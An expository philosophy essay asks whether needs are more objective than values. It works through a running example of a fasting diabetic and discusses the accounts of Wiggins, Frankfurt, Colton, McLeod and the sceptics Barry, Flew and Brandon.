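# Needs and values: how they differ, and whether needs are more objective

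## What needs, wants and values are, and what "objective" can mean

A need is something a being must have to reach some end or avoid some harm. A value, as most people use the word, is a standard by which a person or a culture judges what is worth having or doing. People appeal to both when they argue about what they owe one another, and needs often seem to be the firmer basis. A doctor can show that a patient needs a blood transfusion, but nobody seems able to show in the same way that the patient ought to value a long life more than a religious duty to refuse the blood.

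Because needs seem objective, they have been attractive in politics. Karl Marx wanted a communist society to give "to each according to his needs", and in the 1970s and 1980s development economists, several of them with links to the World Bank, measured poverty by whether people could meet their basic needs. Philosophers are more divided, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Some think nobody can understand moral obligation without the idea of need. Others think needs only look objective and matter only because of the ends they serve. One can also hold that both needs and values are objective.

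### Needs, wants, preferences and values

Ruth has type 1 diabetes and is keeping a religious fast. Her body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up sugar from the blood, and without injections she would become dangerously ill within days, even if she ate nothing. She therefore needs insulin, but she does not want it, partly because she hates needles and partly because she believes an injection would break the fast, though her religious teachers may disagree. A want is a state of mind, a desire for or against something.

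A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats them as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y". Ruth, for example, prefers waiting until sunset to injecting at noon. The fast is one of her held values, meaning a standard she uses to judge what is worth doing. Whether keeping the fast is worth the danger is a question about true value, meaning what is in fact worth having or doing, if anything is, regardless of who believes it.

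People want plenty of things they do not need, and small children regularly refuse food they do need. Needs and wants also differ in their logic. Suppose Ruth needs insulin, and the insulin is the liquid in the blue vial. Then she needs the liquid in the blue vial, whatever she believes about it, though she might want it only because she thinks it is a vitamin. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, follows the philosopher David Wiggins in saying that "need" is not an intentional verb, meaning that it does not stand for an attitude of mind towards something.

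Many readers will know the word "need" from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose hierarchy of needs is a theory of motivation that runs from bodily needs and safety up to self-actualisation. Philosophers usually use the word for a relation between a being and its environment, not for a drive or an urge (Pölzler 2021, *Basic needs in normative contexts*). A tree, for example, needs water even though it has no urges.

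### Asking "what for?"

When someone says that A needs X, it usually makes sense to ask "what for?" If Mary needs a hat, the answer might be that she wants to avoid sunburn, and the listener learns something. But if a baby needs its diaper changed, the question would be very odd, since anybody who knows what babies and diapers are already knows the answer. Philosophers use pairs of examples like this one, from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on needs, to introduce two kinds of need.

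An instrumental need depends on a goal that the person could give up. *To Have a Need* (Colton 2023) gives the example of a smoker who needs a match to light a cigarette. If she decides not to smoke, she no longer needs the match.

An absolute need is one that a being has whatever its goals are, because going without what it needs harms it. Ruth would still need insulin even if she changed all her plans.

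Other writers use "categorical", "fundamental" or "non-contingent" for roughly what "absolute" means here, and Colton uses "welfare need". *Two Philosophies of Needs* (McLeod 2015) lists recent defenders of the view that all needs are instrumental and of the view that some are absolute, and argues that asking "what for?" cannot settle which view is right. A plant needs water to stay alive, so the question has an answer, but staying alive is an outcome for the plant, which has no goals.

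One can also doubt that "need" has two senses. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, proposes that it works like "must". Roughly, something must be so if it is so in every relevant possibility that meets some standard, and the standard changes with the context. On this account, Ruth needs insulin because she gets it in every possible course of events in which she stays alive and well. The smoker needs a match because she gets one in every possible course of events in which she lights her cigarette, assuming there is no lighter around. Fletcher may well be right about the word, but the cases still differ, because the smoker can lose interest in lighting the cigarette and Ruth cannot make herself immune to harm.

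A person can need something without lacking it. Ruth still needs insulin in the hour after an injection, and someone who has slept well still needs sleep in general. Philosophers call a standing need like these dispositional, and they call a need occurrent when the person requires something now.

### Needs and the things that satisfy them

In everyday speech "a need" can mean the needing or the thing needed, which causes much confusion about how far needs vary. A satisfier is the particular food, practice, relationship or institution that meets a need in a given place. Everybody needs food, and Pölzler observes that Austrians meet the need with Wiener Schnitzel and South Koreans with bulgogi. Everybody needs protection from health hazards, but an Inuit family and a family in a malarial region will take different precautions. Lists of what people in two countries say they need may therefore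 differ a lot even if the underlying needs are the same.

Pölzler calls satisfiers "clearly subjective and relative". They are certainly relative to place and person, though "subjective" seems too strong. People can choose among adequate satisfiers, but which ones are adequate is a matter of fact. Ruth's taste can decide whether she uses an insulin pen or a pump, but it can't make a sugar tablet work as insulin. Pölzler in effect allows for this when he says that a state need not provide a diet of nothing but caviar to citizens who would prefer one.

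The line between a need and its satisfier is also not always clear. We can say that Ruth needs insulin, or that she needs a working metabolism, as everyone does, and that insulin is the only satisfier available to her. Both descriptions are true, so whether her need looks universal or peculiar to people like her depends on how abstractly we describe it.

### Five ways of being "more objective"

A claim is objective, in the sense used here, if it is true whatever the person concerned thinks or wants. But someone who says that needs are more objective than values may have any of these claims in mind:

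- Independence: a person can have a need without knowing of it or wanting what she needs.
- Inescapability: people cannot choose to be rid of their needs.
- Discoverability: people can find out what someone needs by ordinary inquiry.
- Universality: needs are the same for everyone.
- Value-freedom: one can state what someone needs without making a value judgement.

Only independence is objectivity proper. The other claims often travel with it, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

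A person can be wrong about what she needs. Pölzler gives the example of a diabetic who thinks she needs sugar when she in fact needs insulin, and adds that whole cultures can make the same sort of mistake, for instance about education. Needs can also conflict with wants. McLeod (2014), in *Absolute Biological Needs*, describes a hunger striker who knows he needs food but doesn't want it. His protest would make little sense if he stopped needing food when he stopped wanting it. Brandon argues in *The Philosophy of Need* that "A needs X" always leaves out some end, by default survival or the avoidance of harm. But even as a sceptic, Brandon accepts that whoever needs a thing needs it regardless of what they think or want.

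However, an instrumental need can be as independent of belief as an absolute one. In one of Fletcher's examples, a candidate needs 2,383 delegates to win a nomination, and her opinion of that number does not change it. Unlike Ruth, she can get rid of her need by dropping out of the race.

That is inescapability, which in McLeod's terms means that one can forsake the satisfaction of an absolute need but not the need itself. Choices can still create or end needs. A skier who breaks a leg needs treatment because of something he chose to do, and surgeons have freed some diabetics from injections by transplanting insulin-producing cells. But nobody can end such a need just by changing their mind. Some needs that come from desires are also inescapable. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave weight to the needs of addicts, who cannot get rid of the desire that creates the need. Held values can be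 just as hard to give up. Ruth, for example, could not stop revering the fast just by deciding to at lunchtime.

People discover their needs roughly as doctors discover illnesses, by inferring them from signs and symptoms or by being told by someone who knows. McLeod rejects the idea that people can simply feel what they need, a view McLeod finds common among philosophers. Someone whose medicine causes thirst can feel a strong urge to drink without needing water. A pain in the knee may be a sign that a person needs something without showing what it is. Thirst is a common symptom of undiagnosed diabetes, but paying attention to it would not lead a patient to the idea of insulin, while a blood test might.

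Still, being discoverable is different from being independent of the mind. A diabetic in 1900 needed insulin, although nobody would isolate it for another two decades. A pollster can find out by ordinary inquiry what people prefer and value, even though those facts are entirely about what is in people's minds.

Ruth's need for insulin is as objective as any need could be, but it isn't universal, because most people don't have it. McLeod makes the same point with kidney dialysis, and says that people share needs only when those needs are described rather abstractly. For example, everyone needs nutrition, but a pregnant woman and a middle-aged man with heart trouble need different diets. Pölzler finds it plausible that basic needs are universal, but says in a note that their objectivity does not entail their universality. People with very different languages and upbringings might develop different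 psychological needs, and what harmed each of them would still be a matter of fact.

Agreement does not make a belief about needs true either. For centuries European physicians agreed that many patients with a fever needed bleeding. Those patients would have been better off without it, even if everyone on earth had agreed with the physicians. Convergence, meaning similarity or agreement across people and cultures, can be evidence of objectivity, particularly where people reached their views separately, but it is not the same thing.

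Value-freedom is the most contested of the five. McLeod distinguishes what an organism needs to survive, to avoid harm, and to flourish. The claim that Ruth will die without insulin is empirical, and one can make it without judging that her survival is good. Saying what she needs for good health requires some standard of health, and saying what she needs for an excellent life requires much more evaluative judgment. Wiggins thinks the idea of harm involves an idea of wellbeing, so on his view even the claim that she needs something to avoid harm is partly evaluative.

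Probably little of our talk about needs is free of values. Colton argues that in ordinary use people need whatever brings their lives closer to going well, not merely to being bearable. He notes that we ask about a friend's unmet needs when we hear that she is not quite doing well, and stop asking when we hear that she is. Fletcher thinks flourishing is too high a standard and literal survival too low. If the standard is anywhere above survival, someone has to judge where a life starts to go badly. Even a need that can be stated without a value judgement may not move a listener. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe observed that an organism needs its environment whether or not anyone wants it to flourish, but whether that fact affects what you do may depend on whether you want the organism to flourish.

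### Held values and true values

Needs can easily seem more objective than values if we compare what people need with what they happen to value, rather than with what is worth valuing. Held values differ between people and between cultures. Ruth reveres the fast, for example, and her brother finds it pointless. Their disagreement doesn't show that there is no fact about whether the fast is worth keeping. Beliefs about needs differ too, but when a diabetic asks for sugar, nobody concludes that there is no fact about what she needs.

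A fair comparison would be between needs and true values, or between beliefs about needs and the values people hold. Comparing needs with the values people hold makes needs look more objective, because it compares facts with opinions.

There may be no true values. Realists about value think some things are worth having or doing whatever anyone believes, and anti-realists deny this. If the anti-realists are right, survival needs, at least, are objective in a way that values are not. But the fact that values vary does not show that the anti-realists are right, since it is plainly true only of held values. The dispute also affects needs beyond survival. If a claim of need relies on a standard of harm that is only somebody's held value, what counts as a need changes with the standard. If the standard is a true value, the claim can be both evaluative and objective.

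The main views differ on whether needs always serve a further end and whether they are the same in every society. Brian Barry, like Brandon, thinks a need always serves some further end. Len Doyal and Ian Gough think physical health and autonomy are needs in any form of life. David Miller adds societal needs, meaning what a decent life requires in a particular society. Doyal, in *Thinking about Human Need*, also describes a relativist view, on which there are no universal needs, only different ones that each belong to the discourse of a particular culture.

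| View | Independence | Inescapability | Discoverability | Universality | Value-freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs are facts about harm (Wiggins) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always | No |
| Some needs are biological facts (McLeod) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in the abstract | For survival needs |
| Needs always serve ends (Barry, Brandon) | Yes, given the end | Only if the end is inescapable | Yes, given the end | Only for shared ends | Not for the choice of end |
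| All human lives have the same basic requirements (Doyal and Gough) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though satisfiers differ | Largely, by intention |
| Some needs belong to one society (Miller) | Yes | Yes, within that society | Yes | For basic needs only | No |
| Cultures decide what counts as a need (relativists) | Not from the culture | Not for the culture | Only in the culture's own terms | No | No |
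| True values are as objective as needs (value realists) | Yes, for both | No shared position | For needs; disputed for values | No shared position | Not required for objectivity |

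## The view that needs are facts about harm

In 1958 Anscombe remarked that to say an organism needs a certain environment is to say that it won't flourish without it. Joel Feinberg later replaced flourishing with harm, so that someone who needs a thing will come to harm without it. David Wiggins, as McLeod notes, added the word "necessarily". These remarks led to the view that some needs are matters of fact that also give people reasons to act.

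If John has a migraine and needs a painkiller, someone carrying painkillers seems to have a reason to give him one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain how needs might bridge "is" and "ought". An arsonist's need for a match gives nobody a reason to hand him one, so the bridge works at best for absolute needs.

### Needs without goals

Plants are the clearest evidence that some needs don't depend on goals. A gardener's goals can give a rose an instrumental need, such as extra feeding before a flower show, but McLeod points out that gardeners also try to find out what their plants need regardless of those goals. If every need came from somebody's goals, there would have been no needs on earth before there were minds, yet wild plants already needed water then.

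People also have needs before they have goals. A newborn baby needs milk although it has no goals yet, and it will never have any unless somebody feeds it. An adult can even give himself an absolute need deliberately. In one of McLeod's cases, someone swallows a poison so that he will need the antidote, perhaps as part of an experiment. Once he has swallowed the poison, he needs the antidote even if he has lost interest in the experiment.

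We learn about needs like these much as we learn that salt dissolves in water. Gardeners see that roses wither when they are dry, and conclude that roses do not flourish without water. McLeod argues that the best explanation is that roses *cannot* flourish without water, which means they need it. Medical diagnosis relies on similar patterns. A patient with a lung disease may know as soon as she feels short of breath that she needs oxygen, but only because she or a doctor once worked out the connection. But McLeod concedes that knowing what a living thing needs to avoid harm, and not merely to survive, seems to be knowledge of value, and this creates a problem later.

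### Frankfurt's three kinds of need

People usually feel more obliged to help when someone says "I need it" than when someone says "I want it". In *Necessity and desire* (2012), first published in 1984, Harry Frankfurt tried to explain when they are right to feel this way. He sorted needs by how they depend on desire.

A free volitional need exists only because of a desire that the person could give up. A man who wants a vintage guitar needs £3,000, but he would not need that much if he settled for a cheaper one. A constrained volitional need also comes from a desire, but one the person cannot give up, such as an addict's craving for a drug. A non-volitional need does not depend on desire. Ruth, the fasting diabetic, needs insulin in this sense, just as other sick people need medicine.

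Frankfurt gives special moral weight only to constrained and non-volitional needs, because these are the only needs that leave a person harmed if others refuse to help. The man without £3,000 can escape his frustration by wanting something else. Helping him get the money only helps him get what he wants, so his need cannot have more weight than the desire it comes from. Frankfurt thinks even the weightier needs do not always take priority over desires, since people often sensibly give up something they need for something they merely want.

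Constrained needs make it harder to separate needs from values. Suppose Ruth cannot stop wanting to keep her fast, and would suffer badly if somebody made her break it. By Frankfurt's test, she seems to need both the fast and her insulin. One could reply that her distress is not harm, or that it is a much smaller harm than dying. Either reply depends on an account of harm, and Frankfurt said little about what harm is.

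### Wiggins's definition

Wiggins starts with the example of a man who says he needs £200 to buy a suit. We might answer that he doesn't need £200, because he doesn't need the suit. The man cannot refute us just by naming something he wants the suit for. As McLeod explains, Wiggins thinks the man would have to show that his life will be blighted without the suit.

*Needs*, an encyclopedia entry by Boltvinik, gives the full definition. A person absolutely needs something if and only if he will come to harm without it, whatever "morally and socially acceptable variation" we can imagine within the relevant time span. Each part of this definition matters to Ruth's case.

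- *He will come to harm without it.* Ruth would become dangerously ill without insulin. It would not be enough that she would be disappointed.
- *Whatever variation.* We have to consider all the ways things might go. If Ruth could stay well without insulin by changing her diet, she would not need it. She can't.
- *That we can envisage.* Wiggins counts only futures that are realistic given the present state of technology, the economy and politics. Somebody might conceivably discover a cure for diabetes tonight, but Ruth still needs insulin tomorrow.
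- *Morally and socially acceptable.* A surgeon might free Ruth from injections by taking the pancreas of an unwilling stranger. That possibility does not count, so she still needs the injections. Wiggins's own example, which Colton reports, is that he needs money to buy shoes partly because it would be wrong to steal them.
- *Within the relevant time span.* Ruth can do without an injection for an hour, but not for a week.

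Some absolute needs matter more than others, and Wiggins has several terms for the differences, including gravity (how bad the harm would be) and urgency (how soon someone must act to prevent it). An hour after an injection, Ruth's need for insulin is as grave as ever but no longer urgent. If she has missed several injections, her need is both grave and urgent.

A need is entrenched if little can be done to change it, and substitutable if something else would do instead. Ruth's need for insulin is entrenched, transplants aside, and hardly substitutable. Her need for a refrigerator to keep spare insulin cool is more substitutable, because a clay pot that cools by evaporation may work instead. Wiggins also calls a need basic if it comes from a law of nature, an unalterable fact about the environment or a fact about the human constitution. Ruth's need for insulin is basic because it comes from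 how human bodies use sugar, even though most people don't need injections.

Wiggins holds that the needs that matter morally are vital needs, which are grave, entrenched and scarcely substitutable. The need for insulin meets all three conditions, and the need for the £200 suit almost certainly does not. The definition therefore classifies clear cases as its defenders want, and it explains why a need can be more pressing on one day than on another but just as real on both.

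### Thomson on inescapable interests

Garrett Thomson tries to explain why needs make good stopping points in an argument. Fletcher quotes his definition of a fundamental need, which is a need for an "inescapable necessary condition" of avoiding serious harm. Thomson adds that the need must not derive from another need or from the person's particular circumstances. By this standard, Ruth's fundamental need is probably for health, and she needs insulin because health requires it in her case.

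Thomson holds that harm is the loss of what satisfies a person's interests, and that interests underlie desires. A lonely widower might want to join a chess club. His friends could persuade him to want to join a choir instead, and he might be just as happy, but they could not persuade him out of the interest in company behind both desires. They can tell him that he ought to want something else, but telling him that he ought not to need company would be pointless, because he can do nothing about it. Thomson says that a person's only choice is to have what he needs or suffer serious harm.

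Thomson therefore regards needs as a "bedrock for evaluation", a phrase McLeod quotes. We can criticise the widower's plans for failing to meet his needs, but not the needs themselves.

This is a good argument that nobody is to blame for having a fundamental need, but it is less clearly an argument that meeting the need is good. A man might have an interest in dominating other people that is so deep he cannot give it up, and be miserable when he has nobody to bully. Telling him to have a different interest would be pointless. Yet we would hardly treat his interest as beyond question, and if we say that missing out on bullying does him no real harm, we are judging that interest.

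### Colton's two replacements

Wiggins's test for whether a person needs something is, in effect, whether she has it in every acceptable future in which she stays unharmed. Colton argues that this gives the wrong answers.

Wiggins's test seems to give the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose you have a painful but useful dental appointment tomorrow. You will be unharmed tomorrow only if you skip it, so it seems to follow that you need to skip it. Or suppose a bomb is wired to the random decay of some atoms and has a 70% chance of going off soon. You obviously need to stay away from it, but in some realistic futures you walk up to it and nothing happens, so by Wiggins's test you don't need to stay away. Necessary truths cause a stranger problem. Every animal born a thousand years from now will be identical with itself in every possible future, including those in which you are unharmed, so apparently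 you need every such animal to be identical with itself.

Colton also imagines someone stranded in a desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. She needs warm clothes, she needs a campfire, and she could use a dune buggy. But any one of these would save her, so she could survive without any particular one. Wiggins can therefore say only that she needs something to keep her warm or get her out. This case seems less damaging than the others, because a defender of Wiggins could say that she has one need, which several things could meet.

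Colton's first replacement compares what would happen if the person had the thing with what would happen if she didn't. She needs it if and only if, without it,

1. some stretch of her life from now on would be unsatisfactory, and worse than it would be with the thing, and
2. her life from now on would be worse in total than it would be with the thing.

To illustrate this with the dentist, suppose each of the next 31 days gets a score out of 10, and anything below 6 is unsatisfactory. If you go, tomorrow scores 3 and the following 30 days score 8 each, for a total of 243. If you skip the appointment, tomorrow scores 8, but toothache lowers the following 30 days to 5 each, for a total of 158.

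If you don't skip it, tomorrow is unsatisfactory and worse than if you had skipped it, so condition 1 holds. But your total is higher, so condition 2 fails, and you don't need to skip it. If you don't go, thirty days that would have been good are unsatisfactory, and your total is lower. Both conditions hold, so you need to go.

Colton rejects the seemingly simpler view that people need whatever would reduce their total unsatisfactory time. One counterexample is a well-off airline passenger who agrees to take a later flight in return for a generous payment. Refusing would spare her a tedious afternoon, but she doesn't need to refuse, because the money more than makes up for it.

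The second replacement deals with risk by applying the same two conditions to expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. Suppose the bomb would kill you, a dead person's day scores 0, and your day scores 8 if you stay unhurt. If you go near the bomb, the expected value of your day is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If you stay away, it is 8. A value of 2.4 is unsatisfactory, and going near the bomb also lowers the expected total for the rest of your life, so you need to stay away even though you might have gone near it and been unhurt.

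Colton counts something in the future as a need only if it is now highly likely to make this sort of difference. You may need to attend a friend's wedding next week to avoid damaging the friendship. You did not need to last year, when the marriage was unlikely, and you will no longer need to if the couple call it off tomorrow.

These probabilities are about the world, not about what the person knows. Suppose you drink from one of two cups and then learn that one of them contained a deadly poison. You would naturally think you needed an antidote. Colton answers that if your cup was clean, you need the antidote only relative to your goal of improving your odds. You could therefore be reasonable about your needs and still be wrong about them, as we should expect if needs are facts.

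Colton's analyses handle the difficult cases better than Wiggins's definition does, but they also make it more obvious that values are involved. Someone has to judge how good a day is and how good it must be to count as satisfactory. Colton draws the line at a life that is going well, but leaves open whether a good life consists in pleasure, flourishing or something else. Ruth might give a day of broken fasting a 2, while her brother, who finds the fast pointless, might give it an 8, and arithmetic can't settle which of them is right.

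### Do "harm" and "acceptable" bring in values?

"Acceptable" is openly a moral word in Wiggins's definition. If it were permissible for a poor man to take shoes from a rich shopkeeper, the poor man would no longer need money for shoes. People with different views about property could therefore disagree about what he needs even if they agree about how going without shoes would affect him. But these moral views mostly affect how people may meet their needs, and a man in a cold climate needs something on his feet whatever we think about theft.

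"Harm" is a bigger problem, because it is the core of the definition. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* records the complaint that the notion depends so much on values that people with different values cannot agree on what is harmful. Defining harm by what people want is one way to avoid disputes about the good life. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, held that to harm someone is to act against his interests, which means doing something that would or might prevent one of his desires from being realised. But on that definition, whoever outbids the man for the vintage guitar he wants harms him. Needs would then depend on wants, and Frankfurt's distinction between the guitar and the medicine would disappear.

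Defenders of absolute needs have mostly accepted that the concept involves values. Wiggins ties harm to wellbeing, and Thomson, like him, calls non-instrumental need a normative concept because it concerns serious harm. McLeod also quotes P. M. S. Hacker, who holds that what we regard as absolute needs depends on our conception of health.

Defenders of this view could add that a word can legitimately describe and evaluate at the same time. Hilary Putnam argued that some words do both, and that we cannot separate the two parts. "Cruel" is a standard example, and according to Boltvinik, "need" and "poverty" are others. Boltvinik complains that economists who strictly separate facts from values treat any poverty line as the researcher's arbitrary choice, which suits people who want to set the line low.

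Putnam's point is a good answer to the charge that claims of need are arbitrary, since a person can be wrong about whether a child needs more food, just as they can be wrong about whether an act was cruel. But it gives little support to the view that needs are *more* objective than values. If "need" works like "cruel", then claims of need are only about as objective as many other evaluative claims.

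### Harm without a view of the good life

The best reply for someone who wants more is that we can recognise biological harm without any view about what makes a life good. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi develop this reply in *Needs, harms, and liberalism* by explaining harm in terms of need, which reverses the usual order of explanation that Wiggins follows.

On this view, a living thing depends on what it needs, such as food and water, and on the capacities it uses to get them. A wild jaguar, for example, has to be able to hunt. Someone harms a living thing if he causes or prolongs damage that removes or reduces such a capacity or stops it from developing. He also harms it if he causes or prolongs conditions around it that interfere with such a capacity. A broken tooth or a viral infection therefore harms a jaguar because it makes the jaguar hunt less well, but purely cosmetic damage does not harm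 it.

McLeod and colleagues want this account partly to separate harm from offence, so that a liberal state can prevent harm without banning offence. Whether a remark offends someone depends on his attitude to it, but whether a jaguar has broken a tooth doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. We can also see that a week without insulin would leave Ruth unable to walk, eat or look after herself, if she lived at all, without settling whether her fast is worth keeping.

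This works very well for survival. It also covers much of health, because most serious illnesses and injuries weaken capacities that help keep a creature alive. A zoologist can explain why losing a leg is bad for a jaguar without relying on a theory of the good life.

But we cannot answer every question about health with biology alone, because our idea of normal functioning already contains a standard, as McLeod accepted in the earlier paper on biological needs. Many Deaf people deny that deafness is a harm, while many doctors treat it as one. The two groups disagree about which capacities a person ought to have and how far society should adapt to people without them, though they may agree about everything that happens in the ear.

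Even the jaguar raises this problem. A jaguar in a well-run zoo probably eats more regularly than a wild one, but McLeod and colleagues think it is typically worse off because it cannot use the "most axiologically significant" of its capacities ("axiological" means having to do with value). They may be right that hunting matters more to a jaguar's life than regular meals do, but a zoologist could not discover that just by recording how long jaguars live and how often they eat, without also judging what sort of life is good for a jaguar.

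McLeod and colleagues rely more openly on values when they turn to needs that only human beings have. They borrow from John Rawls the idea that a person, in the political sense, can judge what is just and can form a conception of a good life. They think hindering these powers harms people. They also recognise needs that people have as free and equal citizens, and accept that moral ideas and social circumstances play a larger part in determining these needs than in determining biological needs.

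A strictly biological account would also leave out many things that people ordinarily say they need. McLeod and colleagues do not count a mild, brief pain as a harm if it does not impair the sufferer's capacities, but most of us would say that someone with a headache needs a painkiller. Fletcher imagines Felipe, who is flourishing until he catches a disease that will cause long periods of moderate pain and make it harder for him to pursue his projects. Felipe surely needs treatment, even though the disease will neither kill him nor destroy his ability to act.

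The list of needs gets shorter as the standard of harm gets stricter. *Broad, subjective, relative*, a 2023 study of how English speakers understand basic needs, notes that defining them by serious harm leaves almost nothing but physiological needs such as food, water and shelter. Pölzler, by contrast, reports that researchers widely agree that basic needs go beyond survival and include things like learning. It is hard to see how a value-free definition could produce this longer list.

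### From the fact to the reason

Even a completely value-free need might not give anyone a reason to act. A tapeworm needs a host just as Ruth needs insulin, but no one thinks we owe the tapeworm a host. McLeod accepts that a person could believe in absolute biological needs and still hold that only beliefs and desires can justify actions.

E. J. Lowe, another defender of needs, goes further and thinks that needs themselves are reasons. He says that needs make actions good in the way that facts make beliefs true. McLeod and colleagues draw on Lowe but trace the moral significance of an absolute need to that of the being that has it. This seems the right way to deal with the tapeworm. Ruth's need for insulin gives her doctor a reason to offer her some because Ruth matters, and the doctor can then work out what would help from the facts about her body. That Ruth matters is a judgement of value,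 though almost everybody shares it, including her brother.

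## The view that needs have no force beyond the ends they serve

If Ruth's need for insulin gives her doctor a reason to act only because Ruth matters, the need itself may contribute nothing, as the political philosopher Brian Barry thought. In *Political Argument* (1965) he treated "A needs X" as short for "A needs X in order to Y", so before helping A we have to ask what Y is and whether it is worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his conclusion that need is "still derivative" and that "the only interesting questions arise in connection with the ends". Antony Flew took a similar view in *The Politics of Procrustes* (1981), and Brandon's version takes its logic from Alan White's *Modal Thinking* (1975).

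Philosophers call a sentence elliptical if it leaves out something listeners need in order to judge whether it is true. "The church is on the left" is elliptical because its truth depends on which way you are facing. Brandon's *O Reason not the Need* (1980) suggests looking for cases where two people seem to contradict each other and yet could both be right. Suppose Mary says she needs a new dress and John says she doesn't, but they have different unstated purposes in mind. Mary is right if she means she needs one to keep up with fashion, and John is right if he means she doesn't need one to look respectable, since her wardrobe is overflowing.

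### The argument in steps

Flew and Barry never set the argument out formally, but it could go like this:

1. Whatever people need, they need for something.
2. A statement of need is therefore incomplete until someone supplies what the thing is for.
3. What the thing is for is always an end, meaning somebody's goal or purpose.
4. When someone needs a thing for an end, others have a reason to provide it only so far as the end is worth pursuing.
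5. So needs give people no reasons beyond those that the ends already give them.

Asking what a baby needs a clean diaper for seems pointless, unlike asking what Mary needs her hat for, but this may be because everyone knows that dirty diapers cause rashes. The diaper may therefore not be a counterexample to premise 1. McLeod, who rejects the sceptics' conclusion, thinks believers in absolute needs can accept that everything needed is needed for something.

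Fletcher gives a harder case, a man who needs to be punished. Someone who believes in retribution may think the man needs punishment because he deserves it, not because it would achieve anything. But this is hardly one of the man's own needs, as insulin is one of Ruth's, so the sceptics could restrict their claim to needs that belong to someone.

Wiggins rejects premise 2. He thinks the absolute sense of "need" already fixes the purpose, which is to avoid harm. "Ruth needs insulin" would then be complete as it stands. This would explain why we can tell the man who wants a £200 suit that he doesn't need £200, while agreeing that he needs it to buy the suit. According to Wiggins, we have switched from one sense of "need" to the other.

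Brandon gives a simpler explanation in *Is "A needs X" Elliptical?* (1993), based on H. P. Grice's account of how listeners work out what speakers leave unsaid. If I tell you that a stranger needs something and don't say what for, you can't be expected to guess her private projects. You will assume she needs it for something anyone would require, such as staying alive or out of serious trouble. On this account, "need" has only one sense, and avoiding harm is the purpose listeners assume by default.

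The evidence seems to favour Brandon slightly. If the word fixed the purpose, competent speakers should mostly agree on that purpose. But in the first experiment of *Broad, subjective, relative*, participants were divided about whether basic needs have to do with avoiding harm, and they were more willing to connect them with flourishing than with serious harm. The experiment was about the phrase "basic need", however, and people may use the verb "need" differently on its own.

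Even if Wiggins is right that the word "need" has a fixed end built into its meaning, sceptics can answer that a need's force still comes from that end. Suppose dressmakers invented the verb "to vogue-need", meaning to require something in order to keep up with fashion. "Mary vogue-needs a dress" would be a complete statement, but nobody would have any more reason to buy her one. Similarly, we have a reason to give Ruth insulin because harm is bad, not because the definition of "need" mentions harm. Wiggins could reply that nobody can sensibly dismiss harm as they can dismiss fashion. That may be true, but the reason to help Ruth would still come from the badness of harm.

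Premise 3 is the weakest. McLeod asks whether an "end" has to be something somebody has in mind. Flew seems to think so. He says there is "always something hypothetically imperative about any need", meaning that I must have the thing *if* I want what it is for. For people too ill to want anything, he appeals to what they would want if they could. Liss, who writes about health care, even says that a man who refuses food in order to starve himself to death does not need food. This is hard to believe, since it would mean that a hunger striker does not need food either.

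McLeod replies to Flew that people need oxygen to breathe whether or not they want to breathe. If they do want to breathe, they must have oxygen, but only because oxygen was already necessary for breathing. McLeod adds that the food a baby needed before it had any goals does not become, in retrospect, a means to the goals it later has.

Alternatively, an "end" could be any outcome, including a plant's survival. Premise 3 would then be harmless, but needs would no longer depend on anyone's goals. White probably held a view like this, though philosophers often group him with Barry and Flew. McLeod points out that White distinguished ends, which people choose, from "end-states", which seem to include all outcomes, and that he accepted needs that do not depend on any mind.

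McLeod concludes that not all needs depend on goals, which seems right. But Barry could give up premise 3 and keep most of his view. He could say that people need things for *outcomes*, and that others have a reason to help only so far as the outcome is worth bringing about. McLeod's arguments don't refute this, since needs that exist without goals could still matter only because something else does.

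### Does the end do all the work?

Premise 4 is hard to resist. Brandon, echoing Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, guesses that a small baby needs at least four hours in a medium oven to be well cooked. This may well be true, but it gives nobody a reason to cook a baby. When a need does give us a reason, as when a friend with a migraine needs a painkiller, it seems to be because we already think the friend's relief is worth having.

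One might object that we also judge ends by needs. We may tell a jockey that his target weight is foolish because he needs to eat more. McLeod notes that if needs got all their importance from ends, they could not be the final test of which ends are good. A sceptic would reply that we are only weighing one of the jockey's ends, winning races, against a more important one, staying healthy.

Barry was wrong, though, if he meant that only ends raise interesting questions. Two doctors may both want a feverish child to recover but disagree about whether she needs antibiotics, and her life could depend on how they settle it.

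A need can also get the full force of its end, while many other means get only part of it. Ruth could keep her spare insulin cool in a refrigerator or a clay pot, so the importance of keeping it cool gives her only a weak reason to buy a refrigerator. But nothing except insulin will keep her alive, so any reason to keep her alive is an equally strong reason to get her insulin.

This is not true of everything people say they need. Brandon admits that we say we need a match to light a fire although a flame-thrower would do. The 2026 paper *Needs of the mind* proposes that "A needs X to achieve O" means roughly that X is the optimal thing for A to use. On this view, someone driving in a nail needs a hammer because it suits the job better than a heavy screwdriver, which might also work. If the screwdriver would do nearly as well, the importance of driving in the nail gives them little reason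 to look for a hammer. Wiggins therefore had good reason to require that vital needs be hard to substitute.

### One meaning or two?

Fletcher agrees with Brandon that "need" has one meaning, but argues from its similarity to "must". The linguist Angelika Kratzer had already explained "must" as having one meaning and a standard that changes with the context. "Rahul is at the bank" is ambiguous, because he could be beside a river or in a queue for a cashier. The meaning of "needs" doesn't seem to change in this way between "Hillary needs water" and "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination". We can replace "needs" with "must have" in both, and it would be strange to say that Hillary must have water but doesn't need it.

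Two senses of "need", instrumental and absolute, would also be too few. Triangles need three sides, and some people think America needs campaign finance reform, but neither need is obviously instrumental or absolute. Fletcher adds that we can't tell from grammar alone which standard a speaker has in mind. "Hillary needs water" could mean that she is dehydrated, that her prize plants are due for watering, or that a dystopian government makes its citizens carry water at all times.

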